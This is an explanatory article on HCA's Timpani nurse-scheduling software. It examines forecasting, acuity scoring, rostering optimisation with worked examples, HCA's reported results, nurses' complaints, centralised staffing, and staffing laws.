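The software recommended more nurses than the hospital supplied, which also complicates the nurses' suspicion that staffing software exists to cut staff. But Park and Newbold (2026), in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, an editorial in a nursing management journal, point out that the study's main reported result was a lower staffing cost. They cite it as an example of how some of the most capable staffing tools already aim to lower labour costs while keeping the recorded measures of care within set limits. They also cite an American Hospital Association survey in which the share of hospitals using predictive AI for scheduling rose from 51% in 2023 to 67% in 2024, though that category may include scheduling patients' appointments.

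In *From Clinical Risk Prediction to Operational Decisions*, Yang, Feelders and Siebes (2026) separated the effect of the forecast from that of the reserve. They simulated an intensive care unit with 30 patients from a public database of real records. A model estimated each patient's risk of needing drugs to support blood pressure, and a staffing rule added up the risks and called in nurses two hours ahead.

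The size of the nursing shortage depended more on the staffing rule than on the model. Three models of differing accuracy left the unit short by 15.0, 16.2 and 16.6 nurse-hours a day, and the most accurate did not produce the smallest shortage. Staffing for the expected number of deteriorating patients, with no reserve, left the unit short by 22.9 nurse-hours a day. Adding a reserve, with the same *z* of 1.28 as in the example above, reduced the shortage to 16.6 and raised the staffing cost by about 18%.

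A forecast that is consistently too low, however, can leave a hospital seriously short of nurses. When Yang and colleagues cut every predicted risk by 30%, the shortage nearly doubled to 30.3 nurse-hours, even with the reserve. A hospital that checks only the average size of its forecasting errors could miss this bias, because a forecast three patients too low counts the same as one three patients too high. The simulation also treated all nurses as interchangeable and counted only patients who deteriorated, so its numbers don't apply to an ordinary ward.

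### When a unit meets its target and is still overworked

All these calculations assume that the hospital knows how much care its patients need. Los Angeles General Medical Center, a public hospital, surveyed more than 1,100 of its nurses and other staff before and after it introduced a new scheduling and staffing system between 2021 and 2023. *A Better Schedule, A Stronger Team*, the hospital's summary of the research, reports that whether nurses felt they had enough staff depended on more than the number of people on duty. A unit "fully staffed on paper" could still feel stretched when acuity was high.

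In the example at the start, a unit with 27 patients, seven of them very ill, needs seven nurses. If the hospital records three of the very ill patients as ordinary, the weighted census falls from 31.7 to 29.7 and the target drops to six nurses. The hospital then sends six and reports that it fully met its target, although its own standard requires seven for those patients.

Acuity scores can be wrong in either direction. Meredith and colleagues note that sorting patients into levels is partly subjective and that wards may have an incentive to choose a higher level because it could bring them more staff. In their data from one English hospital, nurses on general and high-care wards put 59% of patients in the same level. Sorting the patients on a 30-bed ward three times a day can take a senior nurse half an hour. The researchers therefore trained a model to estimate each ward's workload from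 data the hospital already held, such as age, diagnoses and vital signs on admission. It matched the nurses' scores to within 5% on average, but it tended to underestimate the heaviest workloads, so a hospital that relied on it could send too few nurses to the busiest wards.

Software that learns from past work can also set staffing targets that repeat a past shortage. McMahon and colleagues warn that their Zürich model predicts the work that nurses recorded, which may be less than the work patients needed. Suppose the invented unit needs 144 hours of nursing a day but has had only 120 for the past year. Its nurses have skipped some tasks and rushed others, so their records add up to about 120 hours. A model trained on those records will forecast 120 hours, and with five nurses on each shift the unit will appear fully staffed.

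Los Angeles General responded by measuring acuity and putting the scores into its new system, ASTER, which frontline nurses helped design and test. The share of surveyed staff who agreed that the schedule supported good care rose from 41% to 55%, and the share who found scheduling fair rose from 38% to 50%. Inpatient nurses also became more likely to say they had enough staff. The hospital can't attribute these gains to the acuity scores alone, because ASTER also let nurses swap shifts and request time off on their phones, and the worst of the pandemic passed during the same years.

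## How Timpani builds a nursing schedule

Once a unit at an HCA hospital with Timpani has decided how many nurses it wants on each shift, the software drafts a schedule of who will work, and a nurse manager reviews it before posting it. The software can only assign nurses the unit already has. Michael Schlosser, HCA's chief transformation officer, said in KFF's podcast interview *AI at Scale* (2026) that it takes "whoever the team is you have on this unit" and places them where patients are most likely to need them.

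### How HCA and Palantir developed it

In 2021, HCA set up the department responsible for Timpani and asked clinicians what they found hardest about delivering care. Nursing leaders named staffing and scheduling. The developers began by talking to staff at UCF Lake Nona in Florida, and a data scientist, Ray Matsumoto, went to Henrico Doctors' Hospital in Virginia to find out how long managers spent on their schedules. In June 2023, five months after HCA began working with Palantir, two HCA managers presented the system at a Palantir customer event. Timpani was in 130 hospitals by May 2026.

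In the 2025 slides *Empowering Care Teams With the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*, HCA's Schlosser called the old way of scheduling decentralised and "opaque". In the trial, 30% of the departments had no approved staffing grid. Several departments had hired many more people than they needed for their number of patients, and managers deliberately scheduled too many nurses in one department to cover another.

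Schlosser presented this as a problem to fix, but the extra nurses one department schedules for another to borrow are also a reserve. If software removes them from the first department's schedule and the second department gets no extra nurses of its own, both have fewer nurses to call on when the forecast is wrong. Schlosser's slides don't show whether that happened.

### From nurse profiles to a posted schedule

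Timpani uses each nurse's Talent Profile to balance experience across a 28-day schedule, so that no shift consists mostly of new graduates. The profile began as what HCA Healthcare calls a "baseball card" of nursing skills. Susan Patton, a nurse and educator at the company, developed it using Patricia Benner's theory that nurses progress in stages from novice to expert.

Nurses also enter their preferences, such as days off or time for training, and the program decides which to grant. Many hospitals let nurses choose their own shifts within limits, a practice known as self-scheduling, and HCA's managers used self-scheduling data before Timpani. Palantir's Jeremy David told Becker's Healthcare in a late 2023 podcast that "it's not self-scheduling anymore". A nurse who used to pick her own shifts may well feel ignored when the software turns down a request, even if it grants most of her requests.

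The next inputs are the hospital's rules and its forecast of patient numbers. HCA has published some figures on the accuracy of its forecasts for emergency departments, but apparently none for inpatient units. Over the four weeks to 5 March 2025, its forecasts of arrivals at six emergency departments were off by an average of 1.1 to 2.0 patients an hour, according to Schlosser. He didn't give the number of arrivals, so it is hard to judge whether the forecasts were good.

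Schlosser's slides also list "cost data" among the inputs, which HCA's magazine article about Timpani leaves out. HCA hasn't explained whether the program uses these data only to avoid expensive overtime and agency shifts, or also to favour schedules with fewer nurses. Palantir does sell scheduling software partly as a way to save money. Gonzalez, McCourt and Bakkaloglu, in *Unify your hospital to enable data-driven decisions with AI-optimized software*, a talk by Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, blamed spreadsheets and paper for raising nursing labour costs.

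The generator produces a first draft from these inputs. HCA Healthcare says the generator "runs millions of scenarios" to find the best schedule for the unit. The nurse manager then edits the draft and posts it. When staff at TriStar Hendersonville in Tennessee worried about machine errors, Chesaney Leach, who directs medical and surgical services there, told them she would review the schedules herself.

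Managers edited Timpani's drafts more than HCA had expected, making them more like the schedules they would have made themselves. Schlosser told KFF that Timpani was "a little bit of a cautionary tale" because its designers had missed how much a schedule depends on the personal relationship between a manager and her nurses. Because of the edits, HCA saved less time than it had hoped and lost some of the benefit of spreading nurses more evenly.

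Spreading shifts evenly across the week can help nurses as well as the company. Suppose a unit needs six nurses a night and its nurses work 42 shifts a week, which is exactly enough. If a manager does a few favours and schedules eight nurses on Tuesday and four on Saturday, Saturday is two nurses short when it didn't need to be. But the manager may know that one nurse has no childcare on Saturdays and will quit if she has to work them.

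After the manager posts the schedule, nurses can use it on their phones through Timpani Mobile, which HCA calls the program's most popular feature. Staff had downloaded the app more than 26,000 times by mid-March 2025. HCA says staff can make scheduling changes from anywhere, but it doesn't explain in its published accounts which swaps need a manager's approval.

### Why HCA calls it both rules and AI

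HCA describes Timpani's schedule generator as "rules-based", but the company's chief analytics officer, Mangesh Patil, named Timpani first when Becker's Hospital Review asked him for an example of a successful AI project. Both descriptions can be accurate, because Timpani makes its forecasts with machine learning, which finds patterns in past data, and builds the schedules with a separate part of the software.

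The schedule generator is probably an optimiser, meaning that its developers write the rules and a way of scoring schedules, and the program searches for a schedule with a good score. Such a program doesn't need to learn from past schedules. David called this part an "AI optimizer", and researchers have long counted such searches as a branch of AI, but it works very differently from a chatbot. Neither HCA nor Palantir has said that a language model writes the schedules.

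The distinction matters for the dispute because people choose an optimiser's rules and scores. If a schedule is bad, HCA can in principle find out which rule, score or forecast caused it.

### The nurse-rostering problem

HCA has not published the mathematics behind Timpani, but the general task is well known as the nurse-rostering problem. Programs that solve it usually divide the rules into hard constraints, which a schedule must obey, and soft constraints, which it may break with a penalty added for each violation.

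Let *x*(*n*, *s*) be 1 if nurse *n* works shift *s* and 0 if she doesn't. Typical hard constraints are:

| Constraint | Formula |
|---|---|
| Coverage: shift *s* needs at least *d*(*s*) nurses | Sum of *x*(*n*, *s*) over all nurses ≥ *d*(*s*) |
| Licence or skill: at least *k*(*s*) of them must have it | Sum of *x*(*n*, *s*) over nurses who have it ≥ *k*(*s*) |
| Rest: no day shift straight after a night shift | *x*(*n*, night) + *x*(*n*, next day) ≤ 1 |

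Preferences and fairness are usually soft. A fairness rule might, for example, penalise the difference between the nurse with the most weekend shifts and the nurse with the fewest. The program looks for the schedule that obeys all the hard constraints and has the lowest total penalty:

penalty = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + *w*₃*v*₃ + …

Here *v*₁ is the number of times the schedule breaks the first soft constraint, and *w*₁ is the weight given to each violation. Someone has to choose the weights. If refusing a requested day off has a weight of five and an extra weekend shift has a weight of one, the program will give a nurse up to four extra weekend shifts to avoid refusing one request.

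Other companies' products follow the same pattern. Timefold's *Healthcare and Hospital Staff Scheduling Optimization* advertises a program that enforces coverage, skill mix, rest periods and union agreements while respecting personal preferences. Timpani's inputs also fit the pattern, but they don't show which of its rules are hard or what weights it uses.

No program can try every schedule. The hypothetical medical unit described earlier needs seven nurses a night, including the charge nurse, and has 17 to choose from. That gives 19,448 possible teams for a single night and more than 10¹²⁰ possible schedules for 28 nights. HCA's "millions of scenarios" would be a negligible share of these. Optimisers instead rule out huge groups of schedules at once, or start with a reasonable schedule and improve it one swap at a time. The second method often finds a good schedule quickly, but it usually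 can't prove that no better one exists.

### Five nurses and three nights

A much smaller invented unit shows how the constraints work. It needs three nurses on each of three nights, including at least one trained to give chemotherapy. No nurse may work all three nights. Five nurses are available, and only Anne and Bill have the training.

Anne and Bill have asked for Sunday off, and Ellen has asked for Saturday off. The penalty for refusing is five points for Anne, two for Bill and one for Ellen. The table shows two possible schedules.

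| Night | Schedule A | Schedule B |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | Anne, Bill, Carol | Anne, Bill, Ellen |
| Saturday | Anne, Bill, Dan | Anne, Carol, Dan |
| Sunday | Carol, Dan, Ellen | Bill, Carol, Ellen |
| **Requests refused** | None | Bill's |
| **Penalty** | 0 | 2 |

Schedule A has three nurses every night and grants every request, but none of Sunday's nurses can give chemotherapy. A program that only counted nurses would choose it. If the skill requirement is a hard constraint, the program must reject Schedule A and assign Anne or Bill to Sunday. Refusing Bill's request carries a smaller penalty, so the program assigns him.

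The simplest repair to Schedule A would be for Bill and Ellen to trade Saturday and Sunday, but Ellen would then lose her Saturday off, bringing the total penalty to three. Schedule B avoids this by moving Carol and Ellen as well. There are 1,000 ways to choose three of the five nurses for each of the three nights, and 126 of them obey all the hard constraints. Of those, 21 tie for the lowest penalty of two points, so a fairness rule could decide among them.

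Shift swaps made after the manager posts the schedule have to meet the same constraints. Suppose Bill and Dan agree to trade Bill's Sunday shift for Dan's Saturday shift. Each night would still have three nurses and nobody would work all three nights, but Sunday would again have no one to give chemotherapy. An app that checks swaps only for headcount would approve this one.

All of this depends on Timpani having accurate information. If Bill's training had lapsed and his profile still listed it, the program would produce Schedule B and treat Sunday as properly covered. HCA says that Timpani considers competencies, but Rebecca Speas, a nurse in Asheville, has complained that it ignores specialised training. Both could be right if the profiles record experience and licences well but leave out some specialised skills.

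### When there aren't enough nurses

If Dan leaves, the three nights still need nine nurse-shifts, but the remaining four nurses can fill only eight because each can work at most two nights. No software can produce a schedule that meets the demand.

If coverage is a hard constraint, the program reports that it has found no valid schedule when a shift can't be fully staffed. The manager then has to make a conscious choice to find another nurse, relax a rule or accept a gap. If coverage is soft, the program produces a schedule with a gap and adds a penalty of *W* points for each missing nurse. In the formula, the number of nurses on a shift plus the number missing, *u*(*s*), must be at least *d*(*s*).

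Soft coverage is often more practical, because a manager with too few nurses still needs a schedule and can try to fill the gap later. But the schedule then depends heavily on the size of *W*. Suppose Carol asks for both Saturday and Sunday off, at three points each. The program can refuse one of her requests and leave one gap over the three nights, or grant both and leave two. Either way, Bill has to work on Sunday, which adds a two-point penalty.

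| Cost of each missing nurse (*W*) | Total penalty if Carol works two nights (one gap) | Total penalty if Carol works only Friday (two gaps) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 15 | 22 |
| 2 points | 7 | 6 |

With *W* at ten, the program denies one of Carol's requests, but with *W* at two, it grants both and leaves a second gap that it could have filled. A rule that Carol must work her contracted hours might prevent this, but the same trade-off can arise wherever the rules allow more than one schedule. The first gap was unavoidable with four nurses and the second resulted from the value somebody chose for *W*, but the two look the same on the finished schedule.

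HCA hasn't said whether coverage is hard or soft in Timpani. Kalli Lynch, the nurse coordinator at TriStar Hendersonville, said the mobile app alerts staff when a unit needs extra help, so posted schedules must sometimes have gaps. Soft coverage is therefore likely but not certain, because a gap can also open after posting when someone resigns or falls ill.

### What HCA's figures measure

HCA and its partners have published several figures about the schedule generator:

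| Date | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Time to make a schedule cut from 10–20 hours a month to one | HCA managers, in Becker's Hospital Review |
| Late 2023 | Scheduling time cut by over 90%; nearly 99% adherence to preferences | Palantir, on Becker's Healthcare |
| 2024 | Planning time cut from 15 hours a month to three, on average | HealthTrust |
| April 2025 | 98% of requests for days off granted | HCA Healthcare |
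| 2025 | Schedules completed 12 hours faster | Schlosser |

The time savings are plausible. Timefold also advertises a cut of more than 90%, so savings of this size seem to be an ordinary result of automating the work. The later figures show a smaller saving, which could reflect the edits that Schlosser described, a wider range of hospitals or a different way of measuring. The 2025 figure matches the drop from 15 hours to three, so it may be the same result stated differently. It is unclear whether the single hour reported in 2023 included the manager's review.

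The twelve hours saved each month equal one full shift, which helps the manager but does little to increase the number of nurses at the bedside. The invented medical unit has five nurses on every shift and uses 3,360 nursing hours over 28 days. Even if its manager spent all twelve hours caring for patients, she would add less than half a percent to that total.

The 98% figure measures how often nurses got the days off they asked for. HCA didn't give the figure from before Timpani, and managers who made schedules by hand may have granted nearly as many requests. HCA also didn't say whether nurses' requests were limited in number. Schlosser cited the magazine article that gives the figure for days off, but he described the 98% as a measure of having "proficient & expert nurses". There may be two separate results, or he may have mislabelled one.

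An approval rate of 98% can still leave many nurses unhappy. If 7,000 nurses each requested four days off per four-week schedule, HCA would refuse 560 requests every four weeks. A few nurses could also receive most of the refusals, which you couldn't see from an average.

None of these figures measures whether shifts had enough nurses, and the share of requests granted can rise as staffing gets worse. In the example with four nurses, the schedule with one gap grants three of the five requests (60%), while the schedule with two gaps grants four (80%). Testing the union's complaint would require HCA to publish how many nurses each shift needed, how many Timpani scheduled and how many were in the manager's final version.

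Schlosser also reported a 6% reduction in turnover and "2x more reduction in contract labor" (temporary agency nurses). If Timpani caused the drop in turnover, that would help staffing. Using fewer agency nurses could mean that permanent staff filled those shifts or that the shifts went unfilled. The slides don't include the number of nurses per patient, which would show which of these happened.

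### What users have said about it

The favourable accounts come mostly from HCA's magazine. Leach said Timpani gave her more time to talk to her staff and help with patients. Lynch said it was user-friendly and made scheduling easier. Lenora King, a licensed practical nurse at UCF Lake Nona, needed a couple of weeks to get used to it but then preferred it to the old system because it was more convenient.

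These accounts are believable but unrepresentative. All three women work at the two hospitals where HCA first developed and tested its new technology, so the developers were nearby to fix problems. Leach and Lynch also make or oversee schedules, and the people who do that work are the ones who save time. The article presents only King as simply a staff member who uses the system.

The unfavourable accounts come largely from nurses whose shifts the software schedules. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reported complaints from several HCA locations about staffing and ignored shift preferences. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, then studied Timpani as one of three tools in a report on nursing. According to a Chinese news summary, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), union nurses told the institute that Timpani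 had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for leave and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff.

Six shifts in a row would total 72 hours if each lasted twelve. A scheduling program can easily allow this by mistake if its only limit is three shifts a week, because it can put three at the end of one week and three at the start of the next. A separate limit on consecutive shifts would prevent this. The manager could also have created the run of shifts while editing, so finding the cause would require seeing the software's first draft.

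*AI Comes for Nursing*, the institute's report by Wells and Park (2026), opens with Susan, a fictional nurse who is a composite of nurses' experiences. She has to work a night she had asked to have off because she can't find anyone able to override the scheduling system. Her story is hard to reconcile with Schlosser's complaint that managers changed Timpani's schedules too much. But a manager's power to edit a draft may be of little use to a nurse who needs a change after the schedule is posted, especially if she doesn't know whom to ask.

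Schlosser's admission is probably the most informative account, because he had a strong incentive to praise the product. He still expects Timpani to solve a large problem for HCA in the long run. But his description of managers reworking its schedules supports the nurses' view that the software missed things that mattered to the people on the unit.

The App Store reviews of HCA Inspire, the phone app that includes Timpani Mobile, are much weaker evidence. HCA Healthcare's *HCA Inspire* page showed an average of 1.9 out of five stars from 326 ratings. One reviewer complained of constant network errors, and another found it hard to see who else was working. A third, a nurse for more than 15 years, called the app "amazing" for letting her check her schedule and block out days off.

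At least some of these reviews are older than Timpani. HCA promised in its reply to the first that shift swaps would arrive in 2021, two years before Timpani's launch. The app's description also links its schedule feature to a program called Facility Scheduler and doesn't mention Timpani. The low rating therefore reflects frustration with the app, often over basic faults, and has little to do with the quality of Timpani's schedules. The second reviewer wanted to see other people's shifts partly to know "how short staffed we are".

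## Who decides staffing and patient assignments during a shift

After a schedule is posted, nurses call in sick and patients arrive or go home early, so within hours someone has to decide how many nurses each unit gets and which patients each nurse looks after. National Nurses United says that HCA has taken staffing decisions away from hospitals' own managers and given them to an office in Nashville. HCA says that nurses and nurse leaders use Timpani and that the software makes no scheduling decisions on its own. HCA's job notices show that it runs a central staffing operation, but that nurse leaders at the hospitals still take part in the decisions.

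### One evening on a medical unit

On the invented medical unit described earlier, six nurses and a charge nurse are due to start at 7 p.m. The forecast is for 25 patients, so the staffing grid requires only five nurses. The table shows the evening as if the unit were in an HCA hospital that uses both Timpani and HCA's central staffing coordinators. It is based on HCA's descriptions of its software and on job postings for the coordinators.

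| Event | What the software is known to do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1:30 p.m.: one of the six nurses calls in sick | Shows the schedule, which the coordinator updates | The coordinator, who can leave the gap because five nurses are enough |
| 4:00 p.m.: new admissions raise the forecast to 27, which requires six nurses | Predicts patient numbers and supports staffing decisions in some way | The coordinator, with the house supervisor and the unit's director |
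| 4:15 p.m.: the unit needs an extra nurse | Alerts staff through the mobile app | Any nurse can offer to work; it is unclear who approves overtime |
| 5:00 p.m.: nobody has offered, but a surgical unit has a nurse to spare | Unknown whether it suggests whom to float | The coordinator, probably with the house supervisor |
| 7:00 p.m.: the nurses need their patient assignments | Unknown | The charge nurse |
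| 10:00 p.m.: one nurse is running late with medicines | Shows the charge nurse what is overdue | The charge nurse |

The house supervisor is a registered nurse who oversees the whole hospital during a shift. If the forecast had fallen to 20 instead of rising, the coordinator might have sent a nurse home, often without pay, or kept her on call. HCA doesn't seem to have described Timpani's role in that decision, although few staffing decisions affect a nurse's income so directly.

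It is almost as unclear who decides which nurses float to other units. Ben Spears, who leads Timpani's development, told HCA Healthcare that he hoped to use the program to recognise staff who pick up extra shifts or float. Timpani must therefore have some record of who floats, but that doesn't mean it selects them.

### The tools for the day of the shift

Palantir sells software for nurse scheduling, "schedule balancing" and nurse staffing, which it listed as separate functions in a webinar notice. It wrote in the notice that a single hospital could typically have the software running in less than a month. The best-documented example is Cleveland Clinic's Staffing Matrix, which shows managers how many nurses each unit has.

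The campaigners' factsheet from AFSC (2026) names two tools at HCA, a "Nurse Staffing Automation Manager" and the "Day-of Assignment Workflow" mentioned earlier, and describes them only as managing nurses' time. Campaigners could reasonably take these names as a sign that the software makes decisions, but "automation" could mean just sending the same alert to many phones, and the second tool may assign nurses only to units, not to patients.

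HCA has been more open about a different program, the CNC Resource Tool, which it made for its clinical nurse coordinators, or charge nurses. The company's own technology staff adapted the tool from a COVID-19 patient tracker and extended it to medical and surgical units in 2024, according to TechTarget's *How real-time data empowers ‘healthy’ nursing units at HCA*, which doesn't mention Palantir.

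The tool is a phone app that shows admissions, discharges, missing assessments, medication schedules and which nurses have had a break. HCA reports that it has a 90% utilisation rate. Sammie Mosier, HCA's chief nursing executive, gave the example of a charge nurse who sees that a colleague hasn't given a patient's medicine and offers to give it. The charge nurse decides what to do. The app helps her divide the work among the nurses she has, but if the unit is one nurse short, she still has to get another from the staffing office.

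Michael Schlosser, HCA's chief transformation officer, told KFF that the company was also working with OpenAI on a team of AI agents to organise patients' care throughout a hospital. An agent might, for example, message a physical therapist to go next to a patient on the sixth floor who is waiting to go home. He hoped to have something to pilot by the end of 2026. The project is separate from Timpani, and he didn't describe it as a way to set nurse numbers. But an agent that tells staff where to go next would influence a shift much more than a screen that shows who is behind.

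### The central office in Nashville

In April, National Nurses United wrote that Timpani was removing local managers from staffing decisions and "replacing them with a centralized office in Nashville." HCA's recruitment supports much of this claim. Its subsidiary Parallon, which does billing, payroll and other administrative work, has been hiring central schedulers in Hendersonville, a suburb of Nashville.

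Parallon's *Hospital Staff Scheduling Coordinator Mid-Shift* (2025) describes a coordinator who develops schedules for multiple departments, looks for gaps, handles sick calls and is the main contact for shift changes. Parallon preferred applicants with Timpani experience. Its *Staffing Coordinator* (2026) shows that by April 2026 it was advertising a 10 p.m. to 8:30 a.m. shift as part of a round-the-clock service. Parallon's *Supervisor Staffing Coordinator* describes a higher level of management, responsible for arranging float-pool and agency staff.

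HCA has also advertised for two scheduling executives in Nashville. The *COO Hospital Scheduling Operations* would oversee "Centralized Nurse Staffing" and report to the head of contact centres. The duties include expanding centralised scheduling. The *Vice President of Enterprise Scheduling* would cover patients' appointments as well as staff, with duties that include standardising scheduling across the company and leading its strategy on staffing models and shift design.

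The coordinators don't have to be nurses. The April notice requires a high school diploma and familiarity with Microsoft Office, and lists a year's experience in staffing or scheduling as preferred. A nurse who calls to report that her unit can't cope may therefore be talking to someone who has never worked on a hospital unit.

But according to the same notices, coordinators assess staffing needs with house supervisors and department directors, and work with nursing leaders to follow standard staffing grids. The claim that HCA has removed local managers from the decisions therefore goes too far. Many hospitals divide the work this way between their own staffing office and their managers, and staffing clerks there often aren't nurses either. The work also isn't all done in Nashville, since Parallon's *Centralized Staffing Coordinator* is a work-from-home job for people who live within 60 miles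 of an HCA hospital in any of 14 states.

The notices leave out what happens when a coordinator and a house supervisor disagree, and that information would do the most to settle the argument. They also don't identify the hospitals the central schedulers cover, so a nurse at one of the union's 19 HCA hospitals can't tell from the notices whether hers is included.

HCA could have centralised staffing with older software, and a hospital could use Timpani while keeping its own staffing office. But a coordinator in Tennessee can fill a gap in Florida much more easily if both places use the same program. The union is probably right that centralised staffing and Timpani go together, even though the software doesn't give the central office its authority.

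### How both accounts could be true

Mission Health's spokesperson, Nancy Lindell, told the Asheville Citizen Times that Timpani is "a resource used by nurses and nurse leaders", in an article that Cardinal & Pine republished. If Timpani recommended five nurses for the night on the invented unit and a coordinator in Hendersonville agreed, HCA could truthfully say that a person made the decision. But nobody at the charge nurse's hospital would have made it, and she would have to argue for a sixth nurse when the software already showed five.

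Even when a local manager decides staffing, a budget can limit the choice. Suppose HCA's head office allows the unit 4.8 nursing hours per patient day. For 27 patients, that covers an average of 5.4 nurses at a time, as calculated earlier, but the grid requires six.

| Nurses on each shift | Hours used per day | Over or under budget in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Always five | 120 | 288 hours under |
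| Six on 40% of shifts, five on the rest | 129.6 | On budget |
| Always six, as the grid requires | 144 | 432 hours over |

The software allows the manager to approve six nurses every time. But if she has to stay on budget, she must run 60% of her shifts one nurse below the hospital's own grid. In that case, whoever chose the 4.8-hour figure has more influence on those shifts than the program or the manager.

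HCA hasn't published its targets, and its budgets may well allow for rounding, but there is still pressure to control costs. Parallon expects its coordinators to check that staffing follows "productivity and labor guidelines" and to minimise avoidable premium pay, usually for overtime and other shifts at higher rates. HCA's notice for the vice president lists "workforce efficiency and cost management" among the measures of success.

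There are good reasons to let someone outside the unit decide. A charge nurse sees her 27 patients and wants the sixth nurse, but a coordinator who can see twenty units may know that an intensive care unit needs that nurse more. Indiana University Health built its analytics for moving nurses between hospitals for the same purpose, according to *Delta Coverage*. No unit manager could run such a program alone. The objection to outside control is stronger when the outsider's job is mainly to meet a budget, or when the charge nurse has no way to appeal.

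In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, submitted to a Senate forum, Bonnie Castillo (2023), then the union's executive director, argued that hospitals and software companies use clinicians' right to override a recommendation to make them liable for any harm, while limiting how much they can find out about the software. Applied to staffing, her argument means that a charge nurse who accepts five nurses should be able to see why the software recommended five. The number could come from a low forecast, a lean staffing grid or a cost limit, and she would need to argue differently against each.

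### How often people override the software

Managers can certainly change Timpani's monthly drafts, since Schlosser complained about how much they did so. He didn't give KFF a figure, but HCA can probably calculate one, because he said his department tracks whether staff adopt each tool, and Palantir says its platforms log what users do. HCA hasn't disclosed whether managers must give a reason for an edit or whether frequent edits count against them.

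There is less evidence about changes after the schedule is posted. Wells and Park write that employers often expect nurses to use AI tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. They describe Susan, a composite nurse who couldn't find anyone to override the schedule. Parallon's notices suggest that a nurse at HCA could end up in the same position if she asked her manager for a change that is now a coordinator's job. This is a guess, and Susan's story doesn't establish that it happened at any particular hospital.

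Published research on overrides of staffing recommendations seems scarce. The most useful evidence comes from the emergency department that Hu and colleagues studied, where managers seldom followed the software's recommendations. On about half of the day shifts when managers didn't follow them, they couldn't find enough nurses, so they didn't necessarily think the software was wrong.

The union has surveyed nurses about related software that scores patients' acuity. About half said their hospitals used algorithms for this, according to National Nurses United's *Risky Business*. About two-thirds said the computer's score didn't match their own assessment, and 29% said they couldn't override it when they disagreed. Acuity scores often determine how many nurses a unit gets, so a nurse who can't correct a score may have no say in the staffing based on it.

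The survey gives reason to take the complaint seriously, but it doesn't measure Timpani specifically, because hospitals get acuity software from many suppliers. A union that campaigns against AI may also hear more from nurses who dislike it. And a mismatch between a nurse's score and the software's doesn't show which was right. Only the nurse has seen the patient, but nurses' scores can be wrong too.

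Even a full count of overrides at HCA would be hard to interpret. If managers changed only 2% of staffing recommendations, the recommendations might be excellent, or the managers might have learned that nobody would approve a change. It would help to know how often charge nurses asked for more staff than the software recommended, and how often they got the extra staff.

### Federal and state staffing rules

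Nearly every American hospital treats Medicare patients, so it must follow Medicare's rules on nursing. The rules require "adequate numbers" of nurses but don't define "adequate". The hospital's director of nursing, who must be a registered nurse, is responsible for determining how many nurses the hospital needs and what kinds. A registered nurse must also assign each patient's care, considering the patient's needs and the skills of the available staff.

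The federal rules therefore treat staffing and patient assignment differently. A hospital can let software propose patient assignments, but a registered nurse has to make them. For staffing, a coordinator in Hendersonville can find the nurses and fill in the schedule, but the hospital's director of nursing remains responsible for the number of nurses. HCA's statement that Timpani doesn't decide independently partly describes what the law already requires. The weakness of the federal rule is that it sets no minimum number of nurses for an inspector to check a unit against.

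State law adds protections that differ greatly among the seven states where the union represents HCA nurses, which appear to be California, Florida, Kansas, Missouri, Nevada, North Carolina and Texas.

| State | Fixed ratios for hospital units generally? | Staffing committee required by law? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Yes: for example, 1:5 on medical and surgical units and 1:2 in intensive care | No general staffing committee, but bedside nurses help review the system for measuring acuity |
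| Texas | No | Yes: at least 60% of members must be nurses who spend half their time or more on direct care |
| Nevada | No | Yes, at larger hospitals in populous counties: at least half of members must come from direct-care nursing staff |
| Florida, Kansas, Missouri, North Carolina | No | No |

California's ratios apply at all times, including during meal breaks, and hospitals must add nurses when patients' acuity requires it. In California, staffing the invented unit with five nurses for 27 patients would break the law unless the charge nurse also took patients, whether the number came from Timpani, a coordinator or a whiteboard. In Florida, the same staffing would be lawful unless an inspector found it inadequate under the more general rules.

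A staffing committee has less power than a nurse-to-patient ratio. A Texas hospital must give its committee's recommendations significant consideration and use the staffing plan in setting its nursing budget, so nurses there have a formal way to question a target like the 4.8 hours in the example, but they can't veto it. Texas also has a procedure called safe harbor, which lets a nurse protect her licence by formally objecting to an assignment that she believes would put patients at risk, though it doesn't add another nurse to the unit.

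### Laws on automated decisions

None of the seven states seems to have a law in force specifically for software that staffs hospital units. California's privacy rules on automated decisions come closest. Businesses already using such technology must follow them from 1 January 2027. The rules cover the allocation of work to employees and require businesses to tell people when software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

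Under the rules, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who reworks Timpani's draft would easily meet this test, but a coordinator who accepts every recommendation without looking at it would not. HCA hasn't said whether its California hospitals use Timpani, but the test is sensible to apply anywhere.

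Other recent legislation has less to do with staffing. In October 2025, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. A Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026 mainly addresses issues such as intentional discrimination and manipulation, and doesn't regulate how a hospital staffs its units.

### What union contracts can add

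A union contract can require more than the law does. Federal labour law generally requires an employer to bargain over changes to working conditions and to give the union information relevant to bargaining. National Nurses United says HCA hospitals have refused to provide more information about the extent of their work with Palantir. The union's April announcement making this complaint doesn't cite a contract clause limiting Timpani or mention a case before labour regulators.

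Parallon tells its coordinators to follow union agreements where they apply, so a clause on floating or cancelling shifts could bind the central office as well as the hospital. The union wants more than such clauses, and Castillo asked Congress to give nurses a legal right to determine staffing by their professional judgment and to bargain over whether an employer adopts AI, as well as over its effects.

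Nurses at one hospital have already won a written commitment about software that measures acuity. According to the union's magazine, they had demanded to bargain and were preparing to picket when managers stated in a memo that only a licensed registered nurse could make the final decision about how many hours of nursing care were needed. Shin, a nurse on the hospital's professional practice committee, told National Nurses United that it was now up to the nurses to enforce the commitment, for example by insisting that a patient who needs his own nurse gets one.

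## Whether the software left units short-staffed

Some units in HCA hospitals that use Timpani are certainly short of nurses on some shifts, as units are in almost every hospital. The software is at fault only if a unit had fewer nurses than it would have had for the same patients without Timpani. Nobody can observe how many nurses the unit would have had, so anyone testing the claim has to estimate it from the unit's past staffing or from similar hospitals that don't use the software.

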